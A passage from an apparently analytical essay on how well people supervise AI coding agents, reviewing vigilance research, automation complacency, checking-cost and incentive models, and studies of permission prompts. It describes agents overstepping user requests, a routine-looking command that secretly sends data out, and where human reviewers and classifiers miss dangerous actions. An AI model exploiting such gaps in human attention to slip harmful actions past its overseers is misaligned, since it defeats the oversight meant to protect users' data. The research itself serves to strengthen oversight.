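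The theories also differ on what would bring the researcher's attention back. If she is exhausted, a warning just before call 150 might help only briefly, and she would need a rest. If she has judged the feed not worth reading, telling her the agent is about to touch her survey data should restore most of her attention at once. Mackworth's general appeals to pay attention did not help his observers, but such appeals give people no new reason to think the next event matters.

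### Whether experiments create the decline

All of these theories try to explain a decline in attention that psychologists have mostly observed in laboratories. Robert Mackie complained in 1987 that people in real monitoring jobs seldom watch continuously for long. Studies of lifeguards and prison guards found that other duties frequently interrupted their watching.

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, made a more radical objection. He described the decrement as a form of iatrogenic disease, an illness caused by medical treatment. He argued that experimenters and employers force people to monitor displays under poor conditions, and that people sensibly adapt by paying less attention. He therefore blamed the designer of the job rather than a failing capacity in the observer. His later article, *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, is more moderate and attributes the decrement as much to these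 imposed conditions as to the observer's limits.

Hemmerich and colleagues agree that experiments should be more realistic, but reply that vigilance also declines in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* adds air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and airport baggage screening to the list. These examples show that the problem extends beyond Mackworth's clock, but they do not establish how much detection falls on an ordinary shift.

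Sensitivity does not always fall over time. It did not in a study of people looking for signs of cancer in mammograms, and Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the high stakes may be the reason. But people can detect fewer targets as time passes even when their sensitivity has not fallen.

Jumping spiders also detect less as a watch goes on. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, detection rates fell over three periods of roughly four minutes each, from about 80% to 70% in people and from about 57% to 40% in spiders. Spiders presumably don't judge whether a task is meaningful, so the decline probably doesn't depend on such a judgment. But the experimenters imposed the task on the spiders too, so the result doesn't show whether attention also declines when an animal chooses to watch.

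Hancock's argument applies to some agent users more than others. The researcher chose to run the agent, cares about her data and can get up whenever she likes. An employee whose job is to oversee other people's agents all day is much more like the observers in Mackworth's laboratory.

### What pilots think about while monitoring

Airline pilots provide a good test of these ideas because they are experts doing a familiar job. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked 18 Boeing 747 pilots to fly a simulated arrival into New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 responses.

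The pilots could let the computer manage the descent or do more of the work themselves. Those using more automation had more time to think ahead, and were planning or otherwise thinking about the flight more broadly at 56% of the probes, compared with 29% at the lower level. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels, at 18% and 21%. These comparisons are rough because the pilots chose their own level of automation and only 24 of the 144 responses came from the lower level.

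Unrelated thoughts depended more on how the flight was going. They made up 21% of responses when pilots were on course to meet the required altitudes and speeds, but 7% when pilots were about to miss them. When someone in the cockpit was operating the automation controls, 1 response in 43 was unrelated to the flight, compared with a quarter when nobody was. Casner and Schooler suspect the true rates are higher, since these pilots knew someone was evaluating them and the flight was short and demanding.

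Their next study, *Vigilance impossible* (2015), measured whether pilots missed things. Sixteen pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, acted as the monitoring pilot, who watches while a colleague flies. Their duties included calling out when the aircraft approached or left an assigned altitude. Each pilot monitored two arrivals and one approach, each about 16 minutes long, and had nine callouts to make in all.

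The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine. Casner and Schooler attribute none of the misses to depletion, because performance did not decline significantly between the first and third callouts of a flight segment. That conclusion is too confident, because 16 minutes is a short watch and, with only about 47 callouts at each point, the study could easily have failed to detect a ten-point fall like the one in Mackworth's experiment.

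Distraction was a more obvious problem. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. They did not seem to time these other activities to avoid the callouts. In a real cockpit in 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so occupied with a failed indicator light that they did not notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades.

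The monitoring pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 36% of the probes. In laboratory studies such thoughts tend to become more frequent over time, but these pilots were at least as likely to have them at the start of a segment as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest that novices in an experiment gradually learn how rarely they need to pay attention, whereas experienced pilots already know. Someone who has used a coding agent every day for months may also know this from the start.

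The effect of unrelated thoughts on callouts varied with the phase of flight. During arrivals, when altitudes followed one another with few gaps, pilots made 68% of the callouts due just before they reported unrelated thoughts and 91% of those due just before they reported thoughts about the flight. During approaches, which had more gaps, they made 92% and 70% respectively, although the 92% is based on only 13 callouts.

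During approaches, 84% of pilots' unrelated thoughts fell in gaps between callouts, which Casner and Schooler take as circumstantial evidence that pilots let their minds wander when it was safe. But 74% of all the probes also fell in those gaps, so most of this pattern would have appeared even if the pilots had not timed their thoughts at all. Seli and colleagues (2018) provide better support for the general idea, having found that people adjust their mind wandering in anticipation of changes in a task's demands.

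People watching an agent feed have little to anticipate. A monitoring pilot knows which altitude comes next, but the researcher doesn't know when the agent will make a bad call. She may let her mind wander during a stretch that seems routine, just as the agent reaches the survey folder.

The monitoring role itself also seemed to reduce attention. When the automation was doing most of the flying, both pilots were mainly watching it, and they spent similar amounts of time on other activities. Yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 21% of the probes when they were officially flying and at 41% when they were monitoring. The monitoring pilots' rate did not change significantly when their colleague flew by hand, although this is much harder and leaves more room for error. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role may make pilots feel less involved in the flight. If the same is true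 of people watching agents, the researcher may pay less attention when she thinks of the agent as doing the job and herself as the backup, even if the feed is the same.

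## Why people check reliable systems less

The researcher might miss the delete command at minute 30 because her mind wandered while she was watching the feed, or because she opened her email at minute 12, after 60 good calls, and never went back. Mind-wandering is a failure of attention, but opening her email is a decision about how to spend her time. It may be a good decision, since she has little reason to read every line from an agent that is nearly always right. She misses the error either way, so we can't tell from a count of misses which one happened.

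### Missed failures in a flight simulator

The classic experiment is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main version, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed the same, either high (it caught 87.5% of malfunctions) or low (56.25%). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

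After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The average failure rate can't explain this, because the low and high constant-reliability groups together had about as many failures to catch, on average, as the group whose automation alternated between those two levels. People seem to have settled into a routine when the automation was consistent, whereas varying reliability kept them checking it.

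In a second experiment, people had nothing to do except monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was. So the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them when they had other work to do, which suggests that they had shifted their attention to that work. A researcher who only reads the feed is in a situation closer to the second experiment, but answering email at the same time makes it more like the first.

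Even the better routine in that study missed one malfunction in eight, which would be a very poor record for a coding agent. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested much rarer failures, with automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the three-task and simple-task groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The people who only monitored the engine did equally well in both periods.

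This is about as close as the older research comes to the deletion at call 150. It suggests that the timing of a single failure matters most when the watcher is busy with other things or has something very dull to look at. But each person had only one failure to catch, which is too little data to tell whether those who missed it had looked away or had looked without taking it in.

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) raised reliability to realistic levels. Participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and one of the two studies tested whether they would catch a single failure over three sessions. They monitored less well as reliability rose, as they gained experience with the system, and when the monitoring took more thought. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*,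 Bailey's 2004 dissertation, found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored less well overall. An agent feed combines all of these conditions, because its regular users have seen hundreds of successful runs and each line takes some thought to judge.

In this case, experience made people worse at the one thing the automation could not do for them, although experience is often expected to make people better supervisors. Their growing trust was not a mistake in itself, because the system was reliable.

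### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias, a related problem, is giving a machine's output too much weight compared with other evidence. Psychologists have studied it mainly with decision aids, such as warning systems and programs that recommend a diagnosis. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

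In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects experts, and neither training nor instructions prevented it in the studies they reviewed. The review also covers people who looked at the right information and still went along with the machine, so complacency does not always come from looking in the wrong place.

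The researcher could make either kind of error on call 150. If she assumes the deletion is safe because the background classifier did not block it, she makes an error of omission. If the agent first requests permission to remove "redundant exports" and she agrees without opening the folder, she makes an error of commission.

People also rely on signs that the work is good. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. These checks work well for many coding errors, but they miss this deletion because the plan mentions only tidying up and the tests pass without the survey data.

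### How often an ideal monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that the complacency experiments did not show that people were complacent. Calling someone complacent means saying they checked too little, which requires a standard for how much checking is enough. A missed failure does not prove that someone fell short of that standard, because a person with several tasks cannot look everywhere at once, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. In the 1993 experiment, whether people were wrong to neglect the automated task depends on how serious a missed malfunction was compared with poor tracking.

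John Senders made the best-known attempt at such a standard in the 1960s, when he asked how often someone must look at a dial to keep track of it. He borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. If the fastest movement in a signal has a frequency of W cycles per second, an observer can reconstruct the signal from 2W evenly spaced readings per second. An observer therefore needs to look every five seconds at a pointer that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds.

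*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how he tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key when any pointer crossed a limit. They looked at faster dials more often, at close to the predicted rates. In later experiments with six dials, a dial's speed affected how often people looked at it much less than the theory predicted. They looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theory required and at the fastest about half as often.

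Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 people and a modern eye tracker. The overall pattern closely resembled Senders's, but people did not look at fixed intervals. How likely they were to look at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. Other researchers had proposed models of this kind. In Carbonell's, the risk of ignoring an instrument grows with the time since the last look, and the observer should turn to the instrument with the highest risk, weighted by how serious it would be to miss something there.

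Senders's theory carries over poorly to agent feeds. A dial's pointer can move only so fast, so a recent reading limits where it can be now. But an agent can go from reading a harmless file to deleting an irreplaceable folder in one call, so a researcher would have to read every call to be sure of noticing the danger beforehand. Carbonell's idea is more useful because the researcher can look more closely when the agent's messages turn to clearing out old data.

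*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) applies an optimal-sampling model to existing data on complacency. In the model, the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation departed further from this optimum than others did, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. They may still have been learning how to divide their attention. Like any such judgment, this one depends on the penalties assumed in the model.

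### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule makes these costs explicit for a single tool call. Checking pays when

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the call is bad, q is the chance that a check catches the problem if there is one, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and k is the cost of the check. L and k have to be in the same units, such as minutes of the researcher's time. The rule leaves out the cost of false alarms. It also concerns only whether to look, whereas the response criterion concerns how much evidence she needs once she has looked.

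Suppose a check takes half a minute and catches 80% of bad calls, and a bad call normally takes an hour to repair.

| Chance that the call is bad | Loss if nobody catches it | Expected saving from a check | Worth half a minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 60 minutes | 0.24 minutes | No |
| 1 in 50 | 60 minutes | 0.96 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | 7,200 minutes (three working weeks) | 28.8 minutes | Yes |

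When a bad call would lose an hour of work, checking saves as much time as it takes if 1 call in 96 is bad. So a researcher whose agent improves from 1 bad call in 50 to 1 in 200 is right to stop checking ordinary calls. She will miss an occasional error, but that doesn't mean she was complacent. The last row describes the survey folder, if collecting the data again would take three weeks. A check there saves, on average, nearly 60 times as much time as it takes, even though the agent is just as reliable as in the first row. At that reliability, a half-minute check is worthwhile whenever an error would lose more than about two hours.

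Relying on an average error rate can also lead a person to skip the calls that most need checking. Suppose that the run's 200 calls include ten deletions, that 1 deletion in 25 is bad, and that each of the other 190 calls has a 1 in 317 chance of being bad. The average is still 1 in 200, and if every error wastes an hour, checking does not seem worthwhile based on that average. But checking a deletion saves an expected 1.92 minutes, while checking any other call saves only 0.15. Checking the ten deletions would take five minutes and save about 19, whereas checking all 200 calls would take 100 minutes and save 48. The case for selective checking is even stronger if the riskier calls also do more damage when they go wrong, as deletions tend to.

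*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching oversight to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, accepting that people cannot approve every action of an agent on a long task. It also advises relaxing approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability. This is sound only if the agent has proved reliable at the kind of action it will now take without approval. A thousand correct file reads are little evidence that it should delete folders unsupervised.

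A clean record within a single run is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Even if 1 call in 50 were bad, an agent would get through 149 calls without a mistake about one time in twenty. At the break-even rate of 1 in 96, it would do so about one time in five. By call 150 the researcher may feel that the agent is reliable, but she still can't be sure whether its error rate is above or below break-even.

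A person decides how often to check a system based on what she believes its error rate is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a task, warns that optimistic benchmark results can lead users to trust an agent too much and stop verifying its work. It suggests estimating the chance of success at each step from real deployments instead. However, its model accounts only for time, so it is best suited to errors that can be fixed by spending more time.

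The other terms in the rule can change too. Reading the line for call 150 takes a few seconds, but q is low because the line doesn't show what the folder holds. Opening the folder raises both q and k. As the agent improves, q may fall, because people are more likely to miss rare targets even when they are searching for them (the prevalence effect).

L includes only the damage that a check can still prevent, so it depends heavily on how she oversees the run. At an approval prompt, L is the whole three weeks. If she is only watching, checking that line may save almost nothing, because the command has usually run already. Watching then has little value because of how the oversight is arranged, and urging her to watch harder would not change that.

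Accepting a machine's wrong advice can be reasonable for much the same reason. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) considers a person who can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone at an effort cost of λ. Let γ be the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. The person does best to accept the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

where the two probabilities are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Suppose the person would be right 95% of the time, working it out takes five minutes, and the difference between a right and a wrong answer is worth an hour. The person should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 87% of the time, including many that are less accurate than they are. Some of what looks like automation bias may be this trade-off, but the formula cannot excuse someone who is careless when the stakes are high, since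 the last term shrinks as γ + β grows.

### Paying someone else to check

The researcher bears the loss if her data disappear, but an employee who oversees agents for a company may not bear the loss when something goes wrong. In that case, the company has to give the employee a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argue that providing this reason becomes more expensive as AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a company may rationally limit its use of AI, drop the human check, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, even if a person and an AI together would do the best work.

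*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes Bastani and Cachon's result. A worker receives an AI's output, which is wrong with probability p, and chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. The effort costs the worker c(e), and if the output is wrong, the worker corrects it with probability q(e). The employer cannot see the effort, only whether the submitted output is correct, which happens with probability 1 − p + p·q(e).

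The simplest contract pays a fixed sum R for each correct output. The worker then chooses e to maximise

R × [1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

More effort is worthwhile as long as the extra pay exceeds the extra cost. The best choice is where the two are equal:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′ and c′ are the rates at which correction and cost rise with effort. The employer has to raise R in proportion to 1/p to keep effort steady as p falls.

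With the example functions that Yin and colleagues use, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the worker chooses e = R × p. To get an effort of one half, the employer must pay 25 per correct output when 1 in 50 AI outputs is wrong, and 100 when 1 in 200 is wrong. That effort costs the worker only 0.125 per task. Nearly all the pay is for outputs that were already right. At a rate of 25, a worker who submits everything unread still earns 24.5 per task on average, and half effort adds only 0.25.

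A cleverer contract, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, can do better but does not remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that, in the model, pay must grow without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme based only on accuracy. But their general lower bound on pay rises much more slowly than pay under the simple contract. For workers who don't mind risk, the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it rises by about a third when errors fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, while pay under the simple contract rises fourfold.

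It also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine the worker 100 for each missed error, the worker would make the same half effort when 1 output in 200 is wrong, and the expected fine would be only 0.25 per task. Few employers can fine someone 800 times the cost of the effort, but the threat of dismissal may work in a similar way. The model also leaves out professional pride and assumes that the worker knows p exactly.

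Yin and colleagues propose that the employer instead plant AI errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. With the same functions, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 for each catch produces half effort at an average cost of 0.25 per task, however reliable the AI is. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones and the employer already knows the right answers.

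An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that better AI can reduce people's effort enough to make their final decisions worse. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, describes how recruiters used AIs of varying quality to help assess candidates' maths ability from their résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly, and made worse decisions than those with a weaker one. Only those with the weaker AI improved with practice. The incentive model can produce the same result if pay stays fixed. With pay of 25 per correct output, a worker whose AI is wrong 1 time in 25 makes full effort and corrects every error. If the AI improves to 1 error in 50, the worker makes only half the effort, and 1 final output in 100 is wrong.

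According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), workers in a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues have less reason to gather their own information when an AI often makes the decision. An organisation may then do better to leave the decision with people, or even to invest less in the AI's reliability.

Bastani and Cachon's work points to a better way to protect someone's survey data than making the agent deliberately worse. They find that companies benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Cachon also recommends making inspection faster and easier, which lowers k in the checking rule. If the display for call 150 had listed the folder's contents and shown that no other copy existed, the researcher could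 have checked the call properly in a few seconds.

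## How attention changes while people supervise agents

No published experiment appears to have measured, minute by minute, how well people detect errors in an agent feed they are only watching. The closest evidence comes from people answering approval prompts. Researchers have also observed and interviewed a few dozen people who use agents, and Anthropic has published data on how its customers use Claude Code. Together, this work suggests that people pay little attention to an agent's individual steps from the start, with weaker evidence that they pay even less as a session goes on.

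### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that a classifier would take over most approval decisions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

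Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
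|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the gap can't be due to the testers getting harder ones. The classifier's block rate also stayed the same as sessions went on, which suggests that the late commands were no harder to recognise than the early ones. The testers would have added little as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

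The refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, a drop of about as many percentage points as Mackworth found. But observers in the classic laboratory studies detected roughly 70% to 85% of signals at first, whereas five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. If the refusal rate had stayed at 17%, testers would still have approved 83% of the commands, instead of 86%. Nearly all the misses are therefore due to their poor performance from the start.

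### Why the refusal rate fell

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts before the swap may have been the ones who worked fast and read little. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and refuse a dangerous command 20% of the time, the other 20% are hasty and refuse 5% of the time, and nobody changes during a session. Together they would refuse an early command 17% of the time. If only hasty testers reached 50 prompts, the refusal rate there would be 5%, which would produce the whole decline without anyone's attention fading.

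Differences between people probably explain only part of the decline. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, or how many testers had answered 50 prompts by then, so there is no way to estimate how much.

It also does not give a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that testers refused. Suppose that rate was 3% early on. If it was still 3% after 50 prompts, d' fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and testers had almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it had dropped to 0.5%, d' was unchanged and testers had only become more willing to approve commands. If more testers were clicking without reading, refusal rates for dangerous and harmless commands would have fallen in the same proportion, putting the false-alarm rate at about 0.9%.

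The setting probably lowered the refusal rate throughout, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anyone who guessed that the environment was disposable would have correctly concluded that approving the command was harmless. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful.

Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from real projects in May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. So people do approve harmful actions in their own work, but flagged sessions are unusual and users choose which mode to work in. The comparison also doesn't measure what share of dangerous prompts people refuse.

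Outside commentators have mostly accepted the main finding. The programmer Willison (2026) writes that confirmation fatigue is real in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement. He has doubts about the classifier, which still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The testers' responses show how people tend to answer prompts, but a determined reviewer could presumably do much better.

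A passive watcher could do better or worse than the testers. The researcher watching her feed has no prompt to draw her attention, so she is probably more likely than a tester to miss the line altogether. But she also doesn't have to break a habit of pressing "approve".

### When bad commands are common

People catch far more bad commands when bad commands are more common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. It covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per run. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them.

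Bad commands were also common in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The table includes only the participants who approved every action individually.

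| Study | Share of prompts that were bad | Share of bad prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One per session | 86% |
| scalex.dev, game players | 34% | 34% |
| Yan, non-developers | 39% | 40% |

The prevalence effect predicts this pattern. However, the three studies also differed in participants, commands and what people knew about the purpose, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity. An ordinary agent run is much closer to the top row than to the other two.

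Players succeeded partly because they refused commands freely. In 45% of cases, they blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. If users refused this often in real work, the agent would be nearly useless, and they would soon refuse less.

Players improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end. When scalex.dev grouped the runs by how many commands the player had completed, misses rose late in every group. If answering prompts had worn players out, the rise should have depended on how many they had answered. Instead, it came at the end of both short and long runs, which suggests that players were hurrying as the clock ran down. A game with about ten decisions is also too short to test for a vigilance decrement.

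The game's most useful result for agent feeds is that the threat players approved most often, 64.7% of the time, was a command that looked routine. It ran a script, and the agent's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the script also sent data to an outside server. Players missed the game's three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats in the same category and 11.7% for obviously destructive commands.

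Most players either didn't read the log or didn't see what it meant, and the results don't show which. It is similarly hard to tell why someone missed the deletion at call 150, because that line looks routine.

### Looking away while the agent works

Researchers have observed or interviewed only a few people who supervise agents, and those people seldom watch continuously. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers using the coding agent Cline to write a script that copies data between spreadsheets, while a moderator sat in the room and took notes. All four engaged closely with the task while planning it. Three checked the project's files before instructing the agent, and the same three read its plan carefully.

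Once the agent began writing and running code, two of the engineers looked elsewhere in the room. They turned back only when it produced a result or asked a question. A third, looking at the text it had generated, made the remark in the paper's title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the finished script contained.

Catalan and colleagues describe this as a decline in engagement as the task progressed, but time may not be the cause. The engineers had decisions to make during planning and none while the agent was working, so they might have looked away just as readily if the agent had started work immediately. The study had four participants, one short task and no measurements of attention, so it can show that engineers look away but not how often or how soon.

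Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. One developer found that an agent did not recover when corrected midway, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Watching is less worthwhile if catching an error early still means starting over.

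Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, the finding may not hold for the longer tasks people now give agents. It may not hold for ordinary users either, since the developers used agents frequently and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Still, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a more mixed group of twelve students and professionals who described their use of AI. One does something else until the agent has finished, and another scrolls through YouTube.

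People who supervise agents have good reason not to read all the output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each user prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn, the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted only about 45 seconds. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that most people could not read every word of a typical feed as it appears. They have to skim from the start, so their attention is already partial before any later decline.

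Most turns are also far too short for the half-hour decline in attention seen in laboratories. In early January 2026, only 1 turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The previous autumn, that threshold was under 25 minutes. A typical session had about four turns, and the user gave a new instruction before each one. These pauses may help, because even 30-second interruptions reduce the vigilance decrement in the laboratory. The invented 40-minute run would have been one of the longest in the data, and a vigilance decrement could do the most harm in runs like it.

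In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance into sharing personal data. In one condition, a person watched the agent live and could take over at any time. These pairs avoided more of the manipulation than the agent did alone, but supervising also narrowed people's focus and added to their mental load. The experiment compared supervised agents with unsupervised ones, so it does not show how a supervisor's attention changes over time.

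To test whether people catch fewer errors later in a long run, an experimenter could plant an error at a random point and record every time a watcher stopped the agent, including stops for no good reason. Errors have to be rare, so the study would need many people and be expensive. If each person sees only one error, it takes about 250 people with an early error and 250 with a late one to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 85% to 75%. Anthropic's tester study had twice that many people, so a study of this size is feasible.

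### After a failure or a success

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues measured attention more closely than anyone else has with coding agents, although their participants were reviewing the agent's finished code. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two.

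Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and some said that this made them check more thoroughly. Mackworth's observers also did better when they were told how well they were doing. Agent users seldom get such feedback, since nobody tells them about the errors they overlooked.

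A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would fit the flight-simulator finding that people keep checking automation whose reliability varies. But those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants fixed 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a failure and 40% after. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, which may overstate the evidence.

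Smart glasses tracked participants' eye movements, but these did not reliably distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time on tasks in which they recognised the defect. Eye tracking may therefore be a poor way to study attention to agent feeds, since a person can look at a line without thinking about what it means.

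A longer study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months and, unlike the tester study, compared people's later reviews with their own earlier ones. Reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

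Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why approvals of agents' code rose: reviewers got used to the code and inspected it less. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of their code, so it may have improved. Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as evidence that reviewers were making less effort, but this evidence is weak because better code needs fewer comments and deserves approval more often.

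### Whether experienced users watch selectively

Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, and they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

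Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead monitor the agent, intervening when it matters. If so, this is a sensible way to use limited attention, and the rise in automatic approvals is less worrying.

Experienced users' more frequent interruptions may not mean that they watch more closely. Anthropic points out that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also last longer. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, turns that last 1.8 times as long would raise the share interrupted from 5% to about 9%, even if attention stayed the same. That difference in length is plausible because, in Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from people rated as experts in the task set off 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. However, people who are experts in a task may still be new to the product.

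Some interruptions show that people were reading. When a model classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can often notice without following the work. The interruption rate reflects only the problems people noticed, so it would rise if experienced users caught twice as many errors as new users, even if they also missed four times as many.

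Approval rates have a similar weakness because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99 in 100 were harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement, and the figure in the earlier engineering post was 93%. Anthropic takes a rate this high as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The tester study is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

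Many people also avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 about half of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval.

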